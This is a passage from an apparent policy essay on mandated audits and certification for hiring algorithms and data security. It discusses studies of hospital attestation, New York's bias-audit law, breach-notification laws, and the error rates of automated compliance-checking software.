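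Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tried harder to deal with selection. They matched American hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which included protecting patient data, with similar hospitals that hadn't attested. They then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. They found no link with deliberate breaches by insiders. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can see. The early rise in accidental breaches might mean that hospitals had started noticing them.

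It seems fair to conclude that a certificate is worth about as much as the checking behind it, and that its effect may fade.

### The work that would not otherwise happen

There is still a good case for legal duties. Before Local Law 144, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. The 116 audits are flawed, but the researchers could criticise them only because the law had forced employers to pay for them and publish them. The law also created work for independent auditors. A safety engineer can much more easily persuade management to fund a bias test if the test is compulsory.

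Legal duties can also reduce harm. American states adopted breach-notification laws in different years, which let Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compare states before and after adoption. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This reduction is modest, but the laws required only a letter to the people affected.

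Work required by law can displace better work. If the vendor's only tester spends the spring computing shares above the median, nobody tests the cut-off of 60. The law can also prompt testing that would not otherwise happen, and which effect is larger depends on whether the company had a testing budget before the law arrived. Most small employers had none, so they probably gain from the legal duty. A vendor with a serious testing team has more to lose, and it should test the cut-off first and then derive the legal figure from the same data, which takes little extra work.

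### Software that checks compliance

Collecting evidence for many laws is tedious. Eisenberg and colleagues describe staff who read a requirement in one system, do the work in another, and return to the first to report it. Automation can help in two different ways.

Software can produce the evidence as the tool runs. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that an AI system record, for each candidate, what it claimed and the source it checked the claim against. An auditor could then work from these records instead of reconstructing the scoring from old logs. The records would help a Denver applicant whose eight years of experience were misread as eight months, but they wouldn't show whether experience was a fair criterion.

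Software can also check whether the evidence is good enough, in some cases with simple arithmetic. By New York's definition an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to compare with. A few lines of code could flag every such ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built a tool for their company, Eticas.ai, to automate the New York audit. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the reliability of the data and the choice of metrics among the difficulties, and faster calculation can't fix either.

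Reading legal documents is harder to automate, and few studies report error rates in a form that a compliance team can use. *NLP-Based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (Amaral, Azeem and colleagues, 2023) does so for a program that checked 30 real contracts. The program missed 132 of 750 genuine violations (about 18%) and wrongly flagged 76 of the 600 requirements that the contracts met (about 13%).

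Those rates make the program look more useful than it would be in practice, because more than half of the requirements in the test were violated. If a company had 200 requirements and failed to meet 10, then at the same rates the program would find eight of the 10 and raise about 24 false alarms, so three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

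Today's language models are far more capable than the program in that study and should make fewer mistakes. Their error rate is hard to measure, though, because the legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* did not always agree on the correct answers. That benchmark also used 120 excerpts written by a language model about fictional systems, and a real vendor's paperwork is likely to be messier.

Even if the checking software were very accurate, a vendor could run its technical documentation through it, have a language model rewrite the passages that failed, and repeat until everything passed, without changing the scoring tool. Regulators who use such software should therefore also test the tool itself, for instance by submitting trial applications or pressing the stop button.
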